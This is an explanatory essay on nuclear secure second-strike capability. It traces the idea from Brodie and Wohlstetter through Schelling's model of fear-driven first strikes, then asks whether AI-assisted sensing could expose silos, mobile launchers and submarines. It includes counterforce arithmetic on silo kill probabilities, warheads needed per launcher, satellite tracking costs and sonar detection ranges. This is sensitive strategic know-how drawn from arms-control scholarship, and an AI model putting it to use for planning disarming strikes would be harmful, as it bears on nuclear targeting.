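# Secure second-strike capability and whether AI could erode it

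## What a secure second strike is and why it was thought to prevent war

A state has a secure second strike, or assured retaliation, if its nuclear forces could absorb a surprise attack and still do more damage in return than the attacker would accept. American strategists developed the idea in the first fifteen years of the nuclear age, and most later thinking about how to avoid nuclear war builds on it. Since about 2017, analysts have debated whether better sensors, faster computers and artificial intelligence (AI) could take this ability away from the states that now have it.

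A first strike is a nuclear attack that one side makes before the other has used its nuclear weapons, usually in the hope of disarming it. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and their command, as opposed to its cities. First-strike stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis when it fears the other is about to. When both sides have a secure second strike, strategists call the result mutual assured destruction. Nobody has settled how much damage is "unacceptable", and Long and Green (2014) note in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that analysts often disagree about it even though they all use the concept.

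Four ways of basing long-range weapons matter for a second strike. A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that protects a missile from attack, but an enemy can learn its location. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and it survives by moving and hiding. A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying undetected. A bomber is easy to destroy on the ground, but it can take off on warning of an attack, and its crew can turn back.

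### From winning wars to averting them

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that a state would gain very little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own, and that no victory would be worth that loss. The first step in any security program was therefore to guarantee that a country could retaliate in kind if attacked. Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but that from then on it "must be to avert them."

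Brodie saw that this made protecting the striking force the core of national security. He also wrote that retaliation did not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or even the belief in a good chance, would be enough to deter an attack. These two ideas did not seem to conflict in 1946, but rival schools of thought later formed around them.

The numbers came from RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In the summer of 1951, RAND began a study, led by Albert Wohlstetter, of how the American bomber force would fare under atomic attack. It finished the first phase in 1953. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared bases by their distance from targets, from good entry points into enemy defences, from supplies, and from the places where an enemy attack on the base would start. These were mostly logistical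 concerns, but the last distance changed strategy. A base close to the Soviet Union shortens the flight for both American and Soviet bombers, so the team counted probable bomber losses on the ground as well as losses to enemy fighters.

Protection of this kind can also become obsolete. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in a companion paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, that the bomber defences then planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

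Wohlstetter made the case to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), which *Foreign Affairs* printed in January 1959. The essay disputed the near-universal belief that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that can still strike back after an attack, rather than on the relative size of the two arsenals, because one obsolete bomber with one old bomb could destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance of at least one surviving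 such an attack would be around one in a million.

Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of Wohlstetter's and his wife Roberta's writings, credit the two and their colleagues with the working distinction between first-strike and second-strike capability. The essay turns it into a list of hurdles. A retaliatory force must:

1. operate stably in peacetime, at a cost the country can bear, with accidents and false alarms under control;
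2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. penetrate active defences, which in 1958 meant fighters and surface-to-air missiles;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A weapon must clear all six hurdles to be of any use. If it has a 90 per cent chance at each one, its chance of clearing them all is 0.9 to the sixth power, about 53 per cent.

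Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. Scattering weapons and loosening central control helps them survive but raises the risk of accidents. Keeping bombers in the air protects them but is very expensive. Many people believed a third of the American bombers were aloft at any time, when the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time. The case for dispersal depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. When the defender pays to build and run one more base, the attacker has to pay for one more weapon to hit it. Wohlstetter thought this gave the attacker a large advantage, and concluded that dispersal could be justified only up to a point.

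### Why a vulnerable force invites attack

This does not explain why a state would strike at all, since even a successful nuclear war is worse than peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. Schelling (1980) gave the illustration people remember in a later book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. A householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may still shoot if he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

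A simple model of one side's losses, with peace counted as zero, captures the core of the argument. If that side strikes first, it loses F, because some of the enemy's weapons survive and the enemy retaliates with them. If it is struck first, it loses S, which is larger.

| | Enemy was not going to strike | Enemy was going to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | F | F |
| Wait | 0 | S |

If the chance of being struck is q, the expected loss is qS from waiting and F from striking. Striking looks like the smaller loss once q exceeds F/S.

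If F = 20 and S = 100, the threshold is 20 per cent. A leader who sees a 25 per cent chance of attack expects a loss of 25 from waiting and 20 from striking, and so strikes, even though striking is catastrophic and neither side would lose anything if both waited. If both sides have secure forces, a first strike destroys little of the other side's force, so the retaliation is nearly as bad as the attack would have been and F rises towards S. At F = 95, the leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of being attacked before striking. As F approaches S, the threshold approaches 100 per cent, until even near-certainty of an attack would not justify striking first.

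Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, named this threshold the "critical risk" and used it in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) to show how buying more weapons can make a country less safe. He considered a proposal to put slow-launching intermediate-range missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet strike would destroy them, so they would hardly increase Soviet losses from striking first. But if the Soviets waited and America struck first, the missiles would do a great deal of damage. In the terms above, F stays near 20 while S rises from 100 to perhaps 200, so the threshold drops from 20 per cent to 10. Missiles on submarines, or in hardened or mobile bases, have the opposite effect because they raise F.

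Fear of attack feeds on itself less than one might expect, at least among calm decision-makers. Schelling gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally, and set payoffs of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, minus 0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. With a 20 per cent chance of irrational attack on each side, both still prefer to hold back, both know it, and thinking about the other's fears makes neither more likely to attack. Once the chance for either side passes 50 per cent, both attack for certain, with no gradual build-up.

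Schelling's spiral of fear arises when people don't stay calm. If fear makes people nervous and nervousness makes them more likely to shoot, each sees that the other is nervous and the danger grows. Warning systems can create the same spiral between perfectly rational governments. A radar crew that wants to miss fewer real attacks must accept more false alarms, so a government that fears attack more will loosen its criteria for an alarm and become more likely to retaliate when the radar has only detected a flock of seagulls. The other side, seeing this, has reason to loosen its own criteria.

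Secure forces matter even if nobody is planning a war, because they give governments time to check a warning before acting on it. As Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A government whose missiles will survive an attack can wait to find out whether a blip on its sensors was a meteor. Its rival knows this, so it can wait too. The alternative is launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This may deter just as well on an ordinary day, but after a warning someone has perhaps fifteen minutes to choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of the missiles.

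The model leaves out a lot. Nobody can measure F or S, and leaders do not decide by calculating a ratio. The model is useful for showing whether a change tends to make war more or less likely, and that a weapon can make it more likely.

### The arithmetic of survival

A first strike that is very reliable against each weapon can still fail to destroy a whole force. Suppose a state has 100 weapons and the attacker destroys each with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the hundredth power, about 0.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.999 against each one. If the state had only ten weapons, a probability of 0.95 against each would give the attacker a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. Schelling reasoned in the same way, asking how many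 missiles a state could expect to have left and whether those could punish the attacker enough.

That result assumes that each weapon is destroyed or survives independently of the others. The assumption holds reasonably well when each kill depends on separate chance events, such as a missile falling short or a launcher having just driven under a bridge. It fails if a single discovery exposes every weapon of a type. Suppose the attacker has a method of finding submarines that has a 0.95 probability of working on all of them and otherwise works on none. On average, five in a hundred still survive, but the chance of losing all of them is now 95 per cent, and building another hundred submarines does not change it.

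There is at least one clear historical example of this, the no-warning missile, which would have made all the planned bomber defences ineffective at once. Wohlstetter's third hurdle is similar, because if the order to retaliate never gets out, the number of weapons waiting for it does not matter. A state can reduce this risk by keeping several types of weapon that fail for different reasons, since a breakthrough against submarines does not make silos more vulnerable.

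### Easy to keep, or constant work?

Wohlstetter called deterrence in the 1960s "the product of sustained intelligent effort". Patrick Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning British physicist with wartime experience of operational research, thought he was too alarmed. Replying to Wohlstetter and several like-minded strategists in *Encounter* in April 1961, Blackett wrote that they had produced no convincing evidence that Russia could technically achieve a near 100 per cent effective first strike, without which a surprise attack would be insane (quoted in Wharton, *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff*, 1962). The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) agreed with Blackett. It added that Soviet planners could not know how many Polaris missiles might be fired at them from American submarines, which had just begun to carry them, and that such uncertainty is often more effective than a large but predictable force.

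Wohlstetter had already warned against relying on uncertainty. The attacker chooses the day and can first study the defender's weaknesses at every hurdle, so the attacker may be less uncertain than the defender. Wohlstetter had also found a mistaken assumption in Blackett's 1956 book, which judged it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Someone had already done so in secret, which invalidated the calculations Blackett had based on that assumption.

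Around 1960, the Soviet force was the one exposed to a disarming strike. Long and Green quote Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst with access to the intelligence, who concluded in 1960 that Soviet bombers had no ground alert, took six to eight hours to load and were "sitting ducks". Wohlstetter was therefore right that a nuclear power could leave its force open to such a strike, but no strike came, much as Blackett would have predicted.

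Basrur (2014), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, draws the same lesson more generally. He tested both positions against the major confrontations in five nuclear rivalries, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan, and found much stronger support for Blackett's. In his account, states have deterred each other without what Wohlstetter would have called a second-strike capability. This is real evidence, but it comes from only a handful of crises. If a vulnerable force raised the chance of war by two or three percentage points in each crisis, the record would look the same.

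Later scholars extended the debate to world politics. Kenneth Waltz argued that even a small nuclear force deters, because no attacker could be confident of destroying all of it. Robert Jervis argued that the prospect of mutual destruction would lead nuclear powers to compete less intensely for security. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press replied in a 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, that nuclear powers have kept competing for advantage because a survivable arsenal is hard to build and can become vulnerable again, especially as accuracy and sensing improve. They estimate that the Soviet Union did not have assured retaliation until the early 1960s, more than a decade after its first bomb.

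In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of that book, Craig and Amadae (2021) dispute that arms racing proves there was something worth racing for. They argue that states pursue bad policies for decades, and that military planners don't decide whether to go to war. When war loomed over Berlin and Cuba, the United States made major concessions despite massive nuclear superiority. This is a good point about how leaders behave, but it doesn't show whether the forces would have survived an attack, and Craig and Amadae concede the technical claims for the sake of argument.

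Long and Green provide the best historical evidence on that question. They argue that American intelligence has repeatedly found classes of target that experts had declared impossible to find. In the early 1950s, most RAND strategists believed that nobody could locate Soviet air bases. Meanwhile, a project named Wringer was debriefing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and its maps contributed to American target lists.

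To find Soviet submarines, the US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones that exploited a layer of the ocean in which sound travels for hundreds of miles. This was passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a vessel makes instead of sending out a signal. The network gave a rough location, and an attack submarine or patrol aircraft closed in. Soviet missile submarines of the 1960s had short-range missiles and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within reach, so American crews knew where to wait, and sometimes followed one for its whole patrol. At least three times in 1970, an American submarine followed so closely that it collided with the one it was tracking. The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in home waters behind a protective fleet. That made them much harder to hunt, but an American admiral who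 commanded in the Pacific in the mid-1980s said he had felt "very comfortable" about what he could do to them at short notice.

The record is thinner for mobile missiles. In 1985 a presidential directive ordered an urgent program to attack them. Intercepted radio messages could reveal where the launchers went, and a launcher weighing over 100 tons can use only certain roads. Long and Green infer real success from hints and from pages that censors blacked out, but this evidence is only suggestive. Sceptics point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which about 1,500 sorties against Iraqi Scud launchers produced no confirmed kill. Long and Green answer that nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, that Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers instead of radio, and that a nuclear warhead does not need to land as close as a conventional bomb.

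Long and Green take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked in any given year. The official requirement was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles. Destroying 75 per cent of 100 launchers would still leave 25. Deterrence can therefore survive a great deal of successful spying if the force is large, but a country with only a dozen launchers doesn't have that margin.

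So a secure second strike seems to be something states hold for a while and have to renew. For example, the Soviet submarine fleet lost much of its ability to hide to a listening network, then regained a good part of it with a longer-range missile.

### Two jobs for AI

AI could affect this contest in two ways. One is by analyzing sensor data. Much of the work Long and Green describe was already of this kind: stripping noise from underwater recordings, merging reports from many sources into a daily list of Soviet submarines, and, in Iraq after 2003, combining signals from ground, air and space in real time to locate a single telephone caller. Software that does this faster and with far more data bears directly on whether a retaliatory force would survive a first strike, but it cannot recover a sound that no microphone picked up. An estimate of its effect can therefore start with what existing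 sensors detect.

AI could also speed up military research and production, changing which sensors, missiles, interceptors and decoys exist, how soon they arrive and how much they cost. That could shift every hurdle and every cost-exchange ratio, for both attacker and defender. These changes are also far harder to forecast. When Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early claims for new missiles and aircraft, they found large errors, almost all of them too optimistic. One missile's estimated cost rose from about $35,000 to some $2 million in eight years. Blackett, meanwhile, had dismissed a warhead as unlikely when it already existed.

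## Finding and hitting missiles on land

A silo does not move, and an attacker can learn its position from satellite photographs long before a war. The remaining problem is to land a warhead close enough, and the usual estimate of success compares two distances. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which an explosion still destroys the silo. The median miss distance is the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the chance that a single warhead destroys the silo as:

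1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

If the lethal radius equals the miss distance, the chance of destroying the silo is 50 per cent. Halving the miss distance makes the ratio 2 and its square 4, so the chance becomes 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Getting the same result with a bigger explosion takes eight times the yield, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. The formula ignores missiles that fail in flight. It also assumes that a silo is always destroyed inside the lethal radius and always survives outside it, although soil and groundwater vary from one silo to the next. Snyder still considers it a good approximation.

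Lieber and Press used this arithmetic in a wider argument in a 2017 article. They argued that improved accuracy had made hardening ineffective and that remote sensing was doing the same to concealment. They summarised the article in an International Security policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. By their calculation, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. In the formula, this means the ratio of lethal radius to miss distance rose from a little over a third to about 1.8. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, and the news service Inside Science reported the 2017 chance as 80 per cent before the article came out.

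Land-based missiles improved less because they were already more accurate. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) estimates that two Minuteman III warheads had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985, when the miss distance was 183 metres, and have a 96 per cent chance now that it is about 120 metres. A newer fuse, which adjusts the height at which the warhead explodes, helps about as much as cutting the miss distance by a further 40 per cent.

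Accuracy also lets an attacker send more warheads at each silo. Planners used to stop at two, because a warhead that exploded near the silo without destroying it could wreck or deflect the next one, an effect called fratricide. Lieber and Press think this limit has gone, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. They argue that a modern warhead that arrives will destroy the silo, and one that fails on the way will not explode and interfere with the next one. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, sending one at each of 200 silos leaves 20 standing on average. Sending two at each leaves 2, and sending three, or 600 in total, leaves 0.2. These figures assume that failures are independent, which would not be true if the missiles shared a fault.

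AI can add little here because the gains came mostly from better gyroscopes, accelerometers and fuses. The attacker may not need nuclear weapons either. Snyder calculates that American cruise missiles with conventional warheads, which burrow into the ground near a silo and shake the missile inside, would typically succeed well over 90 per cent of the time. But Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these missiles would take hours to reach targets inside Russia or China, which leaves the defender time to notice and launch. A state can also decide not to rely on silos. The United States argued for years in the 1970s about the vulnerability of its silos but, as Snyder recounts, did nothing significant about it, partly because the rest of its arsenal was not exposed in the same way.

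### Why a moving launcher is harder to hit

A mobile launcher has far less protection than a silo, so its survival depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. The attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, and land a warhead before it has moved too far away to be destroyed. Wohlstetter's reasoning about successive hurdles now applies to the attacker. If each of these four steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying any one launcher is about 66 per cent.

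Suppose a launcher drives at 60 km/h. If the attacker last saw it 30 minutes ago, the launcher may be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A warhead that can destroy a vehicle up to 4 kilometres away covers about 50 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 56 warheads, and more in practice because the circles must overlap. If the last sighting was 3 minutes ago, the launcher is within 3 kilometres, and one warhead is enough.

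Roads shrink the area the attacker must cover. If only one road runs through the last known position, the launcher is somewhere along 60 kilometres of it, and eight warheads can cover that stretch. But the attacker must also count the warhead's flight time, which Fetter and Sankaran put at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. A sighting that is 3 minutes old at launch is therefore at least 23 minutes old when the warhead arrives. By then the launcher may be anywhere within about 1,660 square kilometres, and the attacker again needs more than 30 warheads.

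Correcting a missile's aim in flight would take new missiles, because ballistic missile warheads cannot currently manoeuvre after release, about ten minutes into the flight. The United States has also avoided building nuclear missiles that can receive new targets after launch, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the signal. Press recalls an expert who wished that America's enemies would install such a link, because the United States would quickly break into it.

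*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) models an American submarine attack on the DF-31, a Chinese missile carried on an 18-metre launcher that can use ordinary roads. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, assumed that the submarine knew the launcher's location when it fired from 4,000 kilometres away. He also assumed that its missiles would take 14 minutes to arrive and that each warhead would have a lethal radius of about 2.9 kilometres.

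| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed, average Chinese road density | Warheads needed, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

The United States then had 1,632 submarine warheads of the type in the calculation. That was enough to fire 80 at each of 20 launchers, so Li concluded that mobility alone would not save a force of that size. The margin has since narrowed. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, counts just over 1,750 deployed American warheads of all kinds, so using 1,600 of them on 20 launchers would leave almost none for other targets. At 40 km/h, though, destroying the same 20 launchers would take only 160 to 320 warheads. A small force's survival therefore depends almost entirely on whether the attacker knows where the launchers are when it fires.

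### Picking out launchers with AI

AI helps most with identifying targets. Satellites and drones collect more images than people can examine, and software can sort through them. In 2017 the United States launched Project Maven, which used algorithms to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Fetter and Sankaran describe a later American effort to train software to spot preparations for a missile launch in North Korea and elsewhere.

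Combining sensors may matter more than reading any one of them faster. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) compares the problem to Uber, which combined an existing phone network, digital map and payment system into one service. A launcher that a satellite sees only briefly may also pass a security camera, carry a soldier with a phone, or appear in files on a hacked computer. Bracken expects AI to combine such traces and direct the next sensor to the right place, and he doubts that any single technology would be enough. AI can also learn a missile unit's habits. If months of observation show that the unit nearly always drives to one of six shelters, the attacker can watch those six places instead of a whole province.

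False alarms limit all of these methods. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among a million trucks, and software detects 99 per cent of launchers while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of trucks. It flags 99 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, so each alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. An attacker who needs several warheads for each location would not have enough to hit all 1,099. Fetter and Sankaran give a harsher example, in which a false-alarm rate of just 0.01 per cent yields about 100 false targets for every true one.

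If a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, and the attacker acts only when both agree, about 98 launchers and only one truck remain on the list. This is the best case for Bracken's approach, and it depends heavily on the two sensors' mistakes being independent. A good decoy, or a launcher that looks like a truck, can fool both sensors at once.

Software may also overestimate its own accuracy, and an attacker who relied on that estimate would be making a catastrophic mistake. Fetter and Sankaran report a US Air Force experiment with a target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When tested on images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, the program was correct about 25 per cent of the time, but its estimated success rate was 90 per cent.

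*Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (Loss and Johnson, 2019) attributes such failures to scarce training data. There are many photographs of trucks but few of launchers, so a program trained on them can score well by calling nearly everything a truck, which means it misses launchers. Engineers can add artificial images of launchers, but the program then starts to mistake similar-looking trucks for launchers. Nobody can test the result under real conditions either, because a disarming strike would happen only once.

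Loss and Johnson treat difficulty in learning from a few examples as an inherent limit of AI, but newer models are much better at it. Their point about testing is less dated, because on the day of an attack, better software would still have to deal with disguises it had never encountered. Kallenborn replied at the time that human analysts can check what AI finds and send a drone for a second look, and that an attacker needs to know where everything is for only a short time. That is fair, but checking takes time, and a launcher moving at 60 km/h can add many square kilometres to the search area in ten extra minutes.

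### Watching the roads from orbit

Tracking a launcher requires sensors that work at night and through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that darkness and cloud leave land visible to optical satellites only about 30 per cent of the time. They also checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for 64 hours that year. Synthetic aperture radar can form images of parked vehicles in darkness and through cloud. To find moving vehicles, a radar can look for the slight change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from it.

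Li examined a proposed American system of 21 radar satellites and found several ways a missile launcher could escape detection or tracking. Three-storey buildings beside the road would leave the radar less than a one in four chance of seeing the launcher, and trees on both sides would leave almost none. A launcher driving straight ahead at right angles to the radar's line of sight looks stationary, so the radar can lose it for 36 to 100 seconds. Almost every turn also hides it for a moment. After a busy junction, the radar could not tell which vehicle it had been following. The launcher could also be covered with a flat-sided metal cabinet that reflects radar away from the satellite. Li calculated that a modest version would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and a theoretically perfect one to 2,139.

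*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, simulated whole satellite constellations and attacks on both a peer and a weaker adversary. Tracking mobile launchers required 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or existing countermeasures could still defeat the system, and MacDonald judged it unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

Satellites are now much cheaper, which could change these estimates. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a large military radar satellite at about $1 billion. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE was building small ones for $5–10 million each. Launch has become cheaper too. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of launching a kilogram to low orbit at about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket.

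However, small radar satellites save less than their price suggests, because each surveys ground at roughly a hundredth of the rate of a large one. Matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones and cost $0.5–1 billion, not much less than the 2007 figure. If MacDonald's 50 satellites were about as powerful as those in the 2007 study, 5,000 small ones could replace them for $25–50 billion, plus operating and replacement costs. That is far less than a few hundred billion, and a superpower could afford it. So many satellites would also help with some of Li's holes, because when a building blocks one satellite's view, another may have a view from a different side.

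The United States and China are already investing heavily in constellations of many small satellites, according to The Cipher Brief, with radar to watch wide areas, optical satellites to identify what it finds, and AI to combine the two. Cost therefore protects mobile missiles less than it did in 2007 or 2021, and it could protect them even less if AI-assisted research makes a disarming strike practical, as Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Cheaper radar does little to overcome cheap countermeasures, however, since a line of trees blocks a $5 million radar about as well as a $1 billion one.

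A country's size matters at least as much as the price of the satellites. Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's road network and calculated how much of it modern sensors could cover, an analysis Ludvik calls impressive. It shows that a small country with few roads has little room to hide missiles. But as Ludvik points out, Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to countries as big as Russia or China.

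### How the hider can answer

A defender can build dummy launchers, but disguising real launchers as ordinary vehicles may work better. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from hundreds of thousands of similar lorries. Crews can also use landlines instead of radio, as the Iraqis did in 1991.

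Tunnels hide launchers from all overhead sensors. Their weakness is the entrance, which the attacker can watch or try to collapse, so a defender needs many entrances or many tunnels. Jamming can blind a radar for a while, but it also reveals that something in the area is worth hiding. Attacking the satellites would have worked well against a constellation of 21, but would work less well against thousands, because the owner can absorb losses and launch replacements.

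AI can also help the defender hide its missiles. Generative AI could produce fake radio traffic that resembles the real thing, and Fetter and Sankaran think a defender could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. The defender could also use adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that make image-recognition software misclassify it. A change that fools one program often fools others, so the defender does not need a copy of the attacker's software. Programmers have devised many protections against adversarial examples, but in 2020 one group of researchers broke 13 of them. Neither the protections nor the adversarial examples work in every case.

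Press accepts that early algorithms were easy to fool but expects better ones, trained on more data, to make hiding steadily harder. He cites Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* for the opposing view that AI may help deception as much as detection. Press also complains that sceptics tend to take one new sensor at a time, show that it has limits and conclude that mobile missiles are safe. He says the United States has always hunted with many sensors at once and has used its rivals' patrols for practice.

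That is a reasonable criticism of Li and MacDonald, who both studied radar satellites alone. But practice against a rival's peacetime patrols would not fully prepare the attacker's software, because the defender can keep its best decoys and disguises hidden until a war. Fetter and Sankaran recall that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles accidentally confused the American Patriot missile defence by breaking up as they fell. Engineers needed eleven software modifications before the Patriot worked properly, whereas an attacker attempting a disarming strike would have no chance to fix its software and try again.

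With effort, a large country with hundreds of launchers can probably keep enough of them hidden for some time, but a state with a dozen launchers and a few main roads has a much smaller margin for error.

### Launchers in their garrisons

An attacker may not need to hunt for mobile launchers. Moving keeps them safe, but in peacetime many sit in garrisons whose locations the attacker knows. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. A surprise attack on a normal day would therefore catch many of them in buildings that are much easier to destroy than a silo.

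In that case the defender depends on warning. If a launcher leaves its garrison ten minutes before the warheads arrive and drives at 60 km/h, it could be anywhere in about 310 square kilometres, and the attacker needs at least seven warheads for it instead of one. Launchers whose crews need half an hour to get moving would still be in the garrison. Li assumed in 2007 that China would have no effective warning system for the next ten to fifteen years, and so would have to send its launchers out whenever a crisis looked dangerous.

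Watching garrisons is also much easier for AI than searching a country, because the sites are few and the software can learn what a normal day looks like at each. Fetter and Sankaran worry about this kind of monitoring. A government that sees its rival preparing to disperse its launchers may conclude that it has a few hours to strike before they disappear, and such pressure undermines first-strike stability.

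A state can avoid this by keeping part of its force in the field at all times, though this costs money and risks accident or theft. Li proposed a cheaper version for China, which would occasionally move a few missiles to new hiding places in peacetime, under cloud cover, and store their warheads elsewhere. This would leave an attacker unsure where the missiles were without alarming anyone, although the warheads would have to reach the missiles before China could retaliate. Waiting until a crisis to disperse the force is riskier. Bracken thinks full dispersal could provoke the attack it was meant to survive, and that Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to see this.

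## Finding submarines at sea

Ballistic missile submarines are harder to find than mobile launchers, which have to stay near roads that satellites can watch. A submarine can be almost anywhere in millions of square kilometres of ocean, under water that blocks radar and lets light through only a short way. To disarm its owner, an attacker must find every boat on patrol at about the same time and keep contact with each one until a weapon destroys it. A single surviving boat may carry dozens of warheads. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of six boats, its chance of sinking all six is 53 per cent.

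Only submarines at sea count here, because Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assumes that satellites can detect any submarine in port or on the surface. Britain and France have four missile submarines each and often only one on patrol. When only one is on patrol, an attacker with the same 0.9 chance per boat would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving that country with no missile submarines at sea.

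### How long a search takes

Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, calculates how long ten American attack submarines might take to search for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. The five patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea, and the hunters travel at 10 km/h. He favours the hunters by assuming that they detect anything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm, meet no resistance, and know which fifth of the area each target is in. Two hunters can then sweep one target's area in about 63 days.

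That would be enough if the targets stayed still. A moving submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found it after t days is roughly:

1 − e^(−t/63)

This gives a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine after one full sweep and about 95 per cent after six months. Stefanick puts the chance of finding all five at about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. The hunters must also track the first submarine they find until they find the last.

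American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, so hunting them would take at least ten times as long. Russia and China keep most of theirs in "bastions", home waters that they can fill with mines, aircraft and sensors. These areas are smaller, but an intruder risks detection for as long as it searches. If the defender's sensors find intruders three times as fast as intruders find missile submarines, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of detecting first.

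### What a sonar can hear

Passive sonar gave the United States its Cold War successes against Soviet submarines, and it is still the main way to find one without revealing the hunter. Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a tenfold change in power. A passive sonar detects a submarine when:

SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

| Symbol | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SL | Source level | How loud the submarine is, one metre away |
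| TL | Transmission loss | How much the sound fades on its way to the sonar |
| NL | Noise level | Background sound from waves, ships and animals |
| AG | Array gain | How much of that noise a group of microphones can reject |
| DT | Detection threshold | How far the signal must exceed the remaining noise to keep false alarms rare |

In the simplest case, called spherical spreading, sound spreads equally in all directions, and the loss in decibels is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres. Suppose the submarine's source level is 120 dB, the noise is 70 dB, the array gain is 20 dB and the threshold is 10 dB. The sonar can then tolerate a loss of 60 dB, which gives it a range of 1,000 metres. If better processing lowers the threshold by 6 dB, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 66 dB, so its range doubles to about 2,000 metres and the area it covers quadruples. If the submarine's owner then makes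 the submarine 6 dB quieter, the range falls back to 1,000 metres.

A six-decibel gain for the hunter would double the detection range in Stefanick's example. That would halve the time for a full sweep and raise the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days from about 10 per cent to about 45 per cent.

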